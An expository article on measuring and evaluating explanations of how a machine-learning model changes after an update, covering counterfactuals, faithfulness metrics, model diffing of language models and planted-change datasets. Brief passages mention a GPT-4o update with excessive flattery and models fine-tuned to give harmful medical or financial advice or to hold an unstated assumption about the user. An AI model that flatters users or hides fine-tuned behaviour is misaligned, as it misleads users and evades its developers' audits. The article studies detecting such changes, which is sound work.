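# Evaluating explanations of how a machine-learning model changed: metrics and experimental design

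## What it means to explain a change in a model

Once a machine-learning model is in use, its developers usually retrain it on newer data, adjust it for a new task, or replace it with a later release. A *change explanation* is a statement, example, rule or set of features meant to convey how the new model differs from the old one. Until the early 2020s, research on explaining models dealt almost entirely with one fixed model at a time. Newer work on explaining changes covers small classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "accept" and "reject", and language models, where researchers call it *model diffing*.

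### A loan application, before and after

*Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a bank that uses a complicated model, perhaps a deep neural network, to accept or reject loan applications. The model rejects one application because of a low income and a poor repayment record, as the bank's guidelines require. The bank then adapts the model to new data, and the updated model accepts the same application even though the guidelines have not changed. The bank now carries a risk that its rules forbid, so it would want to turn down the update. But it has no complete written policy to check the new model against. If it had one, it would hardly need to learn a policy from data. A person therefore has to approve the update and needs to see what it does.

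The figure the bank is most likely to have is accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. Suppose it holds 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, and that the old model gets 900 of them right and the new one 920. With these same accuracy figures, the update may have changed as few as 20 decisions, if the old model's 100 mistakes include all 80 of the new model's, or as many as 180, if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap at all. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) point out a similar limitation in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*. Statistical tests that detect a change in a model don't show which groups of cases the change affects.

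A full list of the decisions that changed would not explain why they changed, and a model's reasons can change even when its decisions do not. An incremental update keeps the new model close to the old one, so the two may well agree on the whole test set and, as Artelt and colleagues stress, still follow different rules. For example, both versions might reject the same applicant, the old one because of income and the new one because of age. Accuracy scores would not show this change, even though a bank that rejects people because of their age may be breaking the law.

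Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, coined the term *update opacity* for experts' inability to say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Knowing that the new version does better on average does not settle which diagnosis to trust. Hatherley also holds that the usual tools for explaining a model cannot reduce update opacity, since they describe only the current version. This is right about an explanation of the new model alone, but it seems too strong as a general claim, because anyone who has kept the old version can run the same tool on both and compare the results.

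There is also a practical reason to explain the difference and not just the new model. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022) observe in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* that users who already understand the old model would otherwise have to start from scratch after every small adjustment.

### Model adaptation

Artelt and colleagues define *model adaptation* as an optimisation problem. There is an old model $h$ and a set $D$ of new examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. The task is to find a new model $h'$ that is as close as possible to $h$ while fitting the new examples:

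$$h' = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \; \theta(h, g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_i) \approx y_i \;\text{ for every } (x_i, y_i) \in D$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate models, and $\theta$ measures how far apart two models are, for instance by the difference between their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Sometimes the process that produces the data changes over time, which researchers call *concept drift*. If the drift is abrupt, a developer may retrain the model completely rather than keep it close to the old one. The difference between the two models is still worth explaining, and the comparison that Artelt and colleagues propose does not require that one model was derived from the other. Model adaptation in the broad sense therefore includes incremental updates, full retraining, fine-tuning and new releases. The old and new models together form a *model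 pair*.

Muschalik and colleagues distinguish a change in how a model represents its function from a change in the function itself. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, can take on a completely new structure and still return the same answer for every input. For the bank, that would not be a change. But matching on every possible input is a much stronger condition than matching on a test set. The model that switched from income to age matches its predecessor only on the test set, and the two will give different answers for some future applicants.

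### Counterfactuals and two kinds of contrast

A *counterfactual* is a changed version of an input, usually the closest one, that gets a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. In their example an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 fails to get a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. As a search problem, for an input $x$ and a desired outcome $y'$:

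$$x_{\mathrm{cf}} = \arg\min_{z} \; \ell\big(h(z), y'\big) + C \cdot d(z, x)$$

The first term penalises a candidate $z$ whose prediction misses the desired outcome. The second penalises distance from the original input, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between them. A counterfactual describes only the model, so the extra £15,000 may have nothing to do with whether this applicant would repay. The closest counterfactual is not always the most helpful. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several, since some features are easier for a person to change than others.

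A *contrastive explanation* explains why one thing happened rather than another. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people's requests for explanation always have this form, even when they leave the alternative unstated. Researchers call the thing that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. What belongs in the explanation depends on the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a firm that hires Person X. An explanation of why the firm hired X rather than not hiring X leaves out the fact that X applied, because X would have applied in either case. If the question is why the firm hired X rather than Person Y, the explanation also leaves out a college degree that both of them hold.

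In the hiring case, the foil never happened. The bank's question concerns two actual events, since the old model rejected the application and the new one accepts it. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, distinguishes "why P rather than Q", where Q is imagined, from "why P but Q", where both events took place in different situations. The first compares a model's output with another it might have given, but the bank needs a comparison between two models. Hatherley calls explanations of this kind *bi-factual* and notes that researchers have paid them little attention.

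Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P and the absence of any corresponding event in the history of not-Q. If someone asks why a classifier labelled a picture a crow rather than a magpie, a good answer would cite the magpie's white colouring. The beak and feathers don't answer the question, since magpies have those too. This rule is rather demanding when applied to a pair of models. "The new model relies on income" may be true, but it doesn't explain the update if the old model relied on income just as much.

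### Language models and their vocabulary

Language models pose the bank's problem on a larger scale, because they have no short list of features and no single decision to compare. Companies routinely release new versions as refinements of earlier ones, but Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that it often remains unclear what exactly has changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations detect what they were designed to measure and miss shifts that nobody anticipated. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare model diffing to the way programmers review the changed lines of a program instead of rereading all of it. They suggest that such a review might have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o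 before its release, but they did not test this.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its *logits* are the raw scores it gives every token in its vocabulary before it converts them into probabilities. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes at each layer. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset. Developers often fine-tune with a *low-rank adapter*, which means they freeze the original weights and train a pair of small matrices whose product they add to those weights. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores outputs or explanations in place of a human rater.

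### Four forms of change explanation

One way to explain a change is to explain each model separately, using the same tool on the same case, and then compare the explanations. With counterfactuals, the tool takes a rejected loan application and finds, for each model, an altered version that the model would approve. The old model might have required £15,000 more income, while the new one requires a smaller loan. A distance formula can turn that difference into a number. Feature importances can be compared in the same way. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) replaces one feature at a time with a typical value, records how far each model's score falls, and subtracts the old model's figure from the new model's, which gives one signed number per feature. Muschalik and colleagues instead work over a whole dataset, shuffling a feature's values among the cases and measuring how much the model's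 error grows.

An explanation can also be a set of rules describing where the two models disagree. Rida and colleagues pool the training data of both models, mark each case on which the predictions differ, fit a decision tree to those marks, and keep the branches that end in disagreement. They tried this on an artificial loan dataset after shifting the applicants' age, salary and education level, and got four rules. All four apply only to salaries above about 170,825. One also requires an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.62, and covers 199 cases, or 2% of the data. The age limit looks impossible, but the researchers had deliberately distorted the data. Such rules show where the models disagree but not which one accepts the applicant. They also miss cases where both models reject the same applicant for different reasons, which Artelt and colleagues wanted to catch by comparing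 counterfactuals.

An explanation can describe the difference between two models in ordinary sentences. Kempf and colleagues send both models the same 1,000 prompts, drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model lists the differences within each pair of responses, software groups recurring differences, and a language model condenses each group into a statement of the form "Model A does X more". For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one such statement was that the preview version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". Written descriptions can also cover small classifiers. In *VERBA* (2025), a language model receives a table of cases with the predictions of two classifiers and must describe where their decision boundaries differ, using numerical ranges.

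The last form consists of features or directions from inside the network. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) feed both models 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and average the differences over the samples. This gives one direction, a long list of numbers, for each position. They interpret a direction by translating it into the tokens it favours, or by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and adding a direction made the model respond to a request for a joke with baking instructions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the simplest way of translating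 into tokens treats a direction from a middle layer as if it were already in the terms of the output layer, and proposes decoding it by its estimated effect later in the network.

Jiralerspong and Bricken train a separate network, a *crosscoder*, to rebuild the activations of both models from a common stock of features, with some features reserved for one model only. What comes out is a list of candidate differences, each with a label and a demonstration of what happens when someone turns the feature up or down. Their comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B turned up a feature for American exceptionalism on the Llama side. Kocher and colleagues get a similar product without opening the network. For each token $v$ and each stretch of text $x$ they compute the difference in logits,

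$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{old}}(x),$$

and rank the tokens by how often they are among those that fine-tuning boosted most. Someone, or some other model, then has to work out what the ranked tokens have in common.

### Whether it is true and whether it helps

All of these methods will produce an answer for most model pairs, and the answer will often sound sensible. Suppose the bank's loan officer reads that the new model "gives more weight to stable employment". A good update might do that, so the officer may well approve the update. If the new model in fact gives more weight to age, the explanation is worse than none. Hatherley cites experiments in which explanation tools produced reassuring accounts even of untrained models.

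A true explanation might not help the officer either. A list of 400 features with slightly altered weights could be correct and still leave the decision as hard as before. Researchers use *faithfulness* for the degree to which an explanation is true of the models it describes, and *usefulness* for the degree to which it improves someone's predictions or decisions about those models. An evaluation has to assess both.

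## Stating what an explanation claims and how it could be wrong

Suppose the bank's change explanation reads "the new model gives more weight to age". The loan officer might take this to mean that the new model rejects more older applicants, or that it rejects the same people as before for a different reason. An engineer might think it describes the network's internals, or the data the bank used for retraining. The sentence can be true on one reading and false on another, so each reading needs its own test. An evaluator therefore has to choose a reading first and then decide what observation would count against it.

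### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that the two models give different outputs on certain inputs. New inputs of that kind can refute it if the outputs don't differ in the stated direction. Kempf and colleagues hold back 500 prompts to test such claims. For each prompt, an LLM judge decides whether the described behaviour is stronger in the model the statement names, in the other model, or in neither. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour stronger in one of the models, and *accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which that model is the one the statement names. One statement, that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 prompts in 500. The statement is true, but it doesn't describe the model's usual behaviour.

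A second claim is that two models produce the same output for different reasons. *ReasonX* (2026) gives an example of two decision trees that both put the point (2, 2) in class 0. If the first coordinate stays at 2 and the second rises, one tree changes its answer at 3 and the other at 4. The claim is false if both trees return the same class for (2, 3.5). So a claim about reasons implies predictions about outputs on other inputs. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that these inputs should be realistic. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means.) Two models that give the same output as each other for every real applicant may still disagree about a 19-year-old with 40 years of employment, but that disagreement is no reason to explain their decisions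 differently.

Claims about internal representations are easier to get wrong. The method in *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) looks for inputs that one model places close together and the other places far apart. The claim that the models represent these inputs differently would be refuted if new inputs of the same kind were similar distances apart in both models. It is much harder to show that the new model has a feature the old one lacks, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), methods that split activations into a list of features currently cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Finding the feature in the old model under another direction would refute the claim that it is new.

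Terms such as "false positive" also need checking against what was measured. When *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares its method with others, it counts a method as unsuccessful on a model if none of the features the method finds passes a causal test. This criterion measures missed changes rather than false positives, because a method that found one real feature and fifty spurious ones would count as successful.

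Finally, an explanation may claim that certain training data caused the change. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned several language models on bad medical advice. One fine-tuned model told a user to relax and wait for symptoms to persist. The researchers searched the training data for similar text, and then for examples that would push the parameters in the same direction as training on that response. Both searches found cases in which someone with signs of a heart attack is told to relax. As the researchers acknowledge, finding similar text does not show that the model learned from it. The match in parameter changes is better evidence, but still indirect. If a model retrained without those examples gave the same advice, that would count against the claim.

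### Six criteria

*Correctness* means that what the explanation says is true of the two models. *Coverage* is the share of the real change that it mentions. An explanation can do well on correctness and fail completely on coverage. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on a version of Google's Gemma that earlier researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed responses, and one also reported more factual errors. These were real side effects of the training, but neither method mentioned gender. The model never stated its assumption in its responses to the prompts used, so no method that looked only at those responses could have found it. Coverage is hard to score outside such experiments because the scorer has to know what changed.

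*Specificity* means that the explanation is true of the new model and not of the old. When Ciaperoni and colleagues measured which words of a prompt most influenced their fine-tuned model, "headache" ranked first. After they subtracted the original model's scores, "mild" showed the largest increase, which fits a model that has learned to downplay symptoms.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also use a stricter sense, in which the change must come from this particular training and not from any training at all. In one experiment they added the words "but it's probably something serious" to 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, then recommended urgent care significantly more often. The version fine-tuned on bad medical advice barely reacted, going from 2.2% to 3.2%, but a "placebo" version fine-tuned on creative writing showed no significant increase either. They conclude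 that the lost sensitivity is not specific to the medical training. That goes a little too far, because the placebo may not have lost any sensitivity. The effect on it could lie anywhere from −4.3 to 12.9 percentage points, which overlaps much of the original model's range of 2.2 to 17.2. The experiment does show that a comparison with the original model alone is not enough to attribute the change to the bad advice.

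*Causal relevance* means that the difference described in the explanation helps to produce the change in behaviour. In the smallest model that Ciaperoni and colleagues studied, the fine-tuned version's activations diverged most from the original's at the third-to-last layer. When they copied the original model's activations at that layer into the fine-tuned model, its rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points. Doing the same at an early layer had no significant effect. Causal relevance also depends on which outputs are compared. Jacovi and colleagues studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Removing the information that the two sentences share words cut the model's preference for "follows" over "neither" by 0.433 on a scale where the maximum is 1, but cut its preference for "follows" over "contradicts" by only 0.006.

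*Stability* means that the explanation stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded prompt or a new random seed. It is of little use alone, since a tool that always answers "age" is perfectly stable. It can even be the wrong goal when explaining a change. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Ding and Koehn that compares feature importances between a model and a smaller one trained to imitate it, and treats agreement as a sign of faithfulness. If two versions of the bank's model make the same decisions for different reasons, a tool scores better on this test by missing the difference. Rawal and colleagues instead say that explanations should differ whenever the models' mechanisms do.

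The last criterion is *usefulness*. Researchers often measure it through *simulatability*, which is how well a person who has seen the explanation can predict the model's outputs.

*Plausibility*, the degree to which an explanation seems reasonable to people, is not among the six. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility as separate dimensions, because a readable and persuasive explanation can still misdescribe the model. Palikhe and colleagues set out a common plausibility score, which compares the words that an explanation highlights with the words that human annotators marked, and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. This calculation does not use the model's behaviour, so if an update changed the model's reasons entirely but the highlighted words stayed the same, the score would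 not change.

### Why two faithful explanations can give an unfaithful difference

The obvious way to explain a change is to explain both models and subtract. This can fail even when each explanation is good. Suppose a tool gives income an importance of 0.30 in the old model and 0.36 in the new one, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. Both figures are at least six standard errors from zero, so income clearly matters in both models. The difference is 0.06, and its standard error is

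$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.07$$

The difference is smaller than its standard error. A 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, so the importance of income may have risen a lot or fallen. If the errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the bank would need between five and six times as many cases for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the standard error of the difference without extra data. Errors from the choice of cases then tend to affect both figures alike and partly cancel. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.03. Ciaperoni and colleagues pair their comparisons by prompt in this way.

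The two scores may be on different scales, and more data does not fix this. *AOPC* (area over the perturbation curve), a common measure of explanation quality, is the average drop in a model's score as features are removed in order of their supposed importance. Its largest possible value varies between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) finds that it varies even between models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. An AOPC of 0.25 could therefore be nearly the best possible result for one model and mediocre for another, and a change in the raw value after an update may have nothing to do with the quality of the explanations.

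Each model may also have several correct counterfactuals. For example, both the old and new models might have approved an applicant with £15,000 more income or with a smaller loan. If the tool reports income for the old model and the loan for the new one, both counterfactuals are correct, but the apparent change is an artifact of the search. The evaluator can check this by trying each counterfactual on the other model.

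### What the word "faithful" leaves open

So far "faithful" has meant "true of the model", but measures of faithfulness often disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rebuild eight of them in one common form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is an explanation of the model's output on an input $x$, and $s$ is the model's score for that output. Each comparison $\omega$, drawn from the distribution $\nu$, gives an altered version of the input. The rule $\ell$ grades the model's response to each alteration, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades, usually by averaging. The eight measures differ only in $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$.

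Three of them show how much this matters. *Infidelity* treats the importances as predictions of how far the score will fall after small alterations, and takes the average squared error. *Comprehensiveness* removes the features that the explanation picks out and records how far the score falls. *Sufficiency* keeps only those features and again records the fall, which should now be small. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and compare three explanations of the same output, using the top two features of each for the last two measures:

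| Importances of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The explanation in the top row gives exactly the fall in score from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. But the model can use the third and fourth features in place of each other. Removing either one lowers the score by 2 points or less, while removing both lowers it by 19, more than removing the two features that the top row ranks highest.

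Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but readers cannot tell from a list of importances alone what that claim is. On this view, each measure defines its own quantity, so the measures are not better or worse instruments for a single one. The argument is convincing for these eight measures. It is less clear that all notions of faithfulness share one standard, because the common form only covers measures that judge a fixed model by its scores on altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues note that it excludes measures that retrain the model.

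They argue that the setting can sometimes determine the choice. Their example is the notices in which US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The right notice depends on whether a principal reason is the one with the largest share of responsibility or the one most worth fixing, and Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules do not specify which.

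### Adapting the measures to a model pair

None of the eight measures applies to two models without modification. A natural extension is to replace the single model's score with the difference between the two models' scores, $d(x) = s_{\mathrm{new}}(x) - s_{\mathrm{old}}(x)$. Both scores must refer to the same outcome, such as approval, even if the models predict different outcomes.

Comprehensiveness, applied to a model update, measures whether removing the chosen features closes the gap between the old and new models' predictions. Suppose the old model gives an applicant a 40% chance of approval, the new one gives 70%, and the explanation attributes the change to income. If removing income lowers these figures to 10% and 40%, income is important to the new model, whose score drops by 30 points, but it does not explain the update because the gap is still 30 points. If removing income instead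 gives 35% and 38%, the gap shrinks to 3 points and the explanation passes the test.

A sufficiency test would keep only the chosen features and check that the gap between the two models remains. This is riskier with a pair of models than with one, because an application with most of its fields blank is unlike anything in the training data, and their predictions may differ for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Rawal and colleagues avoid blank fields in their single-model measure by finding the real cases that most resemble the input on the chosen features, then checking whether the model's predictions for those cases match its prediction for the input. For a pair, the same procedure could test whether the chosen features predict where the models disagree.

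Infidelity shows most clearly why good separate scores are not enough. For a given alteration, let $r_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $r_{\mathrm{new}}$ be the errors that the two explanations make in predicting its effect. If someone subtracts one explanation from the other, the infidelity of the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_{\mathrm{new}} - r_{\mathrm{old}})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{new}}^2] + \mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{old}}^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{new}} r_{\mathrm{old}}]$$

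The first two terms on the right are the infidelities of the separate explanations. The last depends on whether their errors match. If each infidelity is 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1), the infidelity of the difference can be anything from 0 to 0.04 (a typical error of up to 0.2). An error of 0.2 could easily hide an update that changed the effect of income by 0.05, so the evaluator has to score the difference directly.

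Some other measures cannot detect certain changes. Rawal and colleagues consider two similar models, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on its two features and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. Several popular measures compare only the order and signs of an explanation's feature importances with those of the true weights. They give any explanation the same score for both models, so an update from one to the other would not change the score.

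### The case for a single measure

A single accepted measure would still be worth having, because it would let researchers rank methods and stop them from reporting only the measure on which their own method does best. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, offer some hope of one. They put ten measures into a common framework and prove that one way of assigning importances to features would be optimal on all ten, provided that a way exists that gives the best possible match between the summed importances of any sets of features and the effects of removing those sets.

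This condition is demanding, and the credit example does not meet it. Removing the short credit history lowers the risk score by 4 and removing late payments lowers it by 3, so credit history must have the higher importance. Removing heavy credit use lowers the score by 4 and removing enquiries lowers it by 2.5, so credit use must have a higher importance than enquiries. The importances of credit history and credit use must therefore add up to more than those of late payments and enquiries. But removing the first pair lowers the score by only 4 and removing the second lowers it by 5.5, so no set of importances can satisfy all three comparisons. When features don't interact, this problem does not arise, and a single best answer may well exist.

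Guo and colleagues' practical result does not depend on the proof. They trained a network to produce explanations that do well on all ten measures, and it had the highest overall score across 12 tasks. That is a good reason to use such a tool, but a high average doesn't show whether an explanation supports the particular claim the bank cares about. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree, since the method that scores highest on one measure often scores lowest on another. An evaluator who does this can keep much of the benefit of a single measure by stating, before seeing any results, which one matches the claim.

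## Datasets and kinds of change for testing explanations of classifiers

An evaluator has to know what changed in a model to score an explanation for correctness or coverage. Nobody fully knows this for an ordinary update, so researchers build model pairs around a *planted change*, a difference they introduce on purpose. With small classifiers, they usually do this by changing the training data and retraining rather than editing the model directly. They then check whether the explanation describes the planted change.

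Data can change in two ways. The probability of seeing an input $x$ with a label $y$ splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Loan data can change because different people apply, which changes the distribution of inputs. It can also change because the same applicant should now get a different decision, which changes how labels depend on inputs. Muschalik and colleagues call this second kind of change *real drift* and expect it to require a new decision boundary. A change in the distribution of inputs alone may leave a good model unchanged, so it is a less reliable way to make a model change for a test.

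### Counterfactuals on five datasets

Artelt and colleagues tested their comparison of counterfactuals on five datasets. For four of them, they computed counterfactuals for the same cases under the old and new models and plotted the differences for each feature.

The simplest test moves a synthetic distribution. Each data point has two features and belongs to one of two classes, each with its own bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In the first set, a threshold on the first feature separates the classes. In the second set, the distributions have moved, and separating the classes also requires the second feature. The model is a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which stores each feature's average and spread within each class. After the researchers adapted it from the first set to the second, the counterfactuals for 200 new points changed markedly in the second feature, as expected from the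 design.

We can see why in a linear model whose boundary passes through the origin and whose weights $w$ have length 1. The closest counterfactual of $x$ is then $x - (w^\top x)\,w$. For the point (2, 1), old weights of (1, 0) give the counterfactual (0, 1), which changes only the first feature. New weights of (0.8, 0.6) give (0.24, −0.32), so the second feature also has to fall by 1.32.

Artelt and colleagues split the Boston housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features, on one feature, the nitric-oxide level (NOX). Areas with a NOX of at most 0.5 went into the first set and the rest into the second. They fitted a linear regression to the first set, refitted it on both, and looked for counterfactuals with a predicted price of 20, give or take 5. The two models' counterfactuals differed almost only in NOX. The researchers found this reasonable because they had split the data on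 NOX and would expect it to matter for house prices.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The dataset records NOX as a number below 1, while the property-tax feature is in the hundreds. In an ordinary linear regression on the whole dataset, NOX has by far the largest coefficient, about −18 compared with about 4 for the number of rooms, and much of that is due to its scale. The smallest change that leads to a different predicted price may therefore be a change in NOX, whichever feature the experimenter splits on. The researchers do not mention rescaling the features. Splitting on another feature would show whether NOX still ranks first.

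The Boston housing dataset also caps prices at $50,000, which distorts any regression at the top end. One of its features is calculated from the share of Black residents, so the maintainers of the scikit-learn library removed the dataset.

Swapping a class changes the task. The activity-recognition data come from 30 volunteers who wore a smartphone while walking and climbing stairs. Artelt and colleagues fitted a naive Bayes classifier to tell walking from walking upstairs, then adapted it to tell walking from walking downstairs. Apart from some noise, the counterfactuals changed mainly on the Y axis of the accelerometer and the X axis of the gyroscope. The researchers found both changes plausible, because switching between upstairs and downstairs should affect the first and walking straight might show up on the second, but they do not really know the ground truth. The swap guarantees that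 the model has something new to learn, but researchers still can't be sure which sensor axes it will use.

The German credit data contain 1,000 loan applications. Artelt and colleagues used seven features, including the loan amount, the duration and the applicant's age. They fitted a decision tree to applicants aged 35 or under, then refitted it on everyone. After the refit, a few of the counterfactuals that turn a rejection into an acceptance involved a larger loan. The researchers consider this inappropriate, and most banks would agree. The finding is useful, and anyone can confirm it by submitting the altered applications to both models. But it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure of the method. With the Boston data, the researchers were satisfied because the explanation included the feature they had split on. Here they split on age and were satisfied with a finding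 about the loan amount.

They also used the credit data to test a way of preventing such changes. It adds a third term to the training objective:

$$\theta(h, h') + C \sum_i \ell\big(h'(x_i), y_i\big) + C' \sum_j \ell\big(h'(x'_j), y'_j\big)$$

The first two terms are for ordinary model adaptation. The third is meant to keep chosen counterfactuals valid, where each $x'_j$ is an altered application and $y'_j$ is the answer the new model should give it. With this term, almost no counterfactual required a larger loan. An evaluator could use the same idea to plant a change, because a model trained with the third term differs from one trained without it by a known intervention on known inputs.

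The coffee data contains drift that nobody introduced deliberately. A camera recorded the light reflected by three types of coffee bean at 288 wavelengths, on three dates in 2020. Artelt and colleagues trained one logistic regression on the measurements from 26 June and another on those from 14 August, and repeated the comparison with 28 August. They took the June samples that the first model classified correctly and the later model got wrong, searched for changes to each sample that would make the later model classify it correctly, and averaged those changes at each wavelength. They used this method here instead of subtracting one model's counterfactuals from the other's. Only a few wavelengths stood out consistently. The researchers knew that the data had drifted but had no independent account of how, so they could not check this result.

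They repeated the analysis on the synthetic points and the activity data, using only the cases where the two models' explanations seemed to differ most (10 of the 200 points, and 500 of the activity samples, or about a third). The same features stood out, with less noise. They conclude that the selection finds the relevant cases. That may be true, but selecting the largest differences would also sharpen a pattern that came from noise.

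All five tests used models simple enough that changes could be read directly from the coefficients of a regression, the branches of a small tree or the stored averages of a naive Bayes classifier. The researchers instead compared their explanations with the change in the data, which is only a guess about what the model learned. The guess is poor when the two sets come from splitting the data on a feature such as age. If the same lending rule holds at every age, a tree that has learned the rule from younger applicants need not change when older ones arrive. A split also narrows the feature's range in the first set, and halving a feature's spread doubles the standard error of its slope in a linear regression, other things being equal. The slope may then change after refitting only because the first estimate was imprecise.

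### Switching the rule

An experimenter who writes the labelling rule can say much more precisely what should change. Muschalik and colleagues did this with STAGGER, an artificial stream of objects whose size, colour and shape each have three possible values. At first, an object belongs to class 1 if it is small and red. After 1,250 of the 2,000 samples, the rule changes to medium or large. Three of the 27 combinations satisfy the first rule and 18 others satisfy the second, so perfect models of the two rules would disagree on 21 combinations, or 77.8%. Over 100 runs with each of three kinds of model, the average disagreement was between 77.5% and 77.6%.

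The rules also determine the correct feature importances, where importance again means the extra error from shuffling a feature's values. Under the first rule, shuffling colour causes an error when the object is small (probability 1/3) and its colour changes from red to another colour or the reverse (probability 4/9). Colour's importance is therefore 4/27, or 0.148, and size has the same importance. Under the second rule, shuffling size causes an error in 4/9 of cases, or 0.444, and shuffling colour has no effect. Size should therefore gain 0.296, colour should lose 0.148, and shape should stay at zero. For a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the labels of the most similar past examples, the measured changes were 0.290 for size, −0.148 for colour and 0.000 for shape.

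Few tests of explanations give results this clear, but a switch that reverses most of the answers is also easy to detect. The bank's harder problem is a pair of models that agree on almost every test case but follow different rules, and we can learn little about that problem from STAGGER in this form.

The second test of Muschalik and colleagues uses the Agrawal generator, which produces artificial loan applications with nine features. Under the first rule, approval depends on age and salary. Applicants under 40, for example, need a salary between 50,000 and 100,000. After 13,333 of 20,000 samples, education replaces salary in the rule and the age bands stay the same. In a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote), the importance of salary fell by 0.221 and that of education rose by 0.304, as expected. The importance of commission also fell by 0.071, which looks like a mistake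 because neither rule uses commission. So does the rise of 0.134 for age, since its bands had not changed.

Commission is easy to explain, because applicants in this generator who earn more than 75,000 get no commission, so a model can use it as a clue to salary. For age, Muschalik and colleagues suggest imperfect training, but they also note that a feature's importance can change because the rest of the rule has changed. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, calculate that a perfect model of the first rule would give age an importance of 0.342. Age makes no difference to applicants who earn less than 25,000 or more than 125,000, because the rule rejects them all. Under the second rule, age matters at every level of education. If the three age groups and five education levels are equally common, shuffling age changes the answer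 in 4/9 of cases, which gives age an importance of 0.444. The importance of age should therefore rise by about 0.10 even between two perfect models, which supports the second explanation. An evaluator who looked only at which features had changed in the rule would mark a largely correct result as an error.

### Exchanging features

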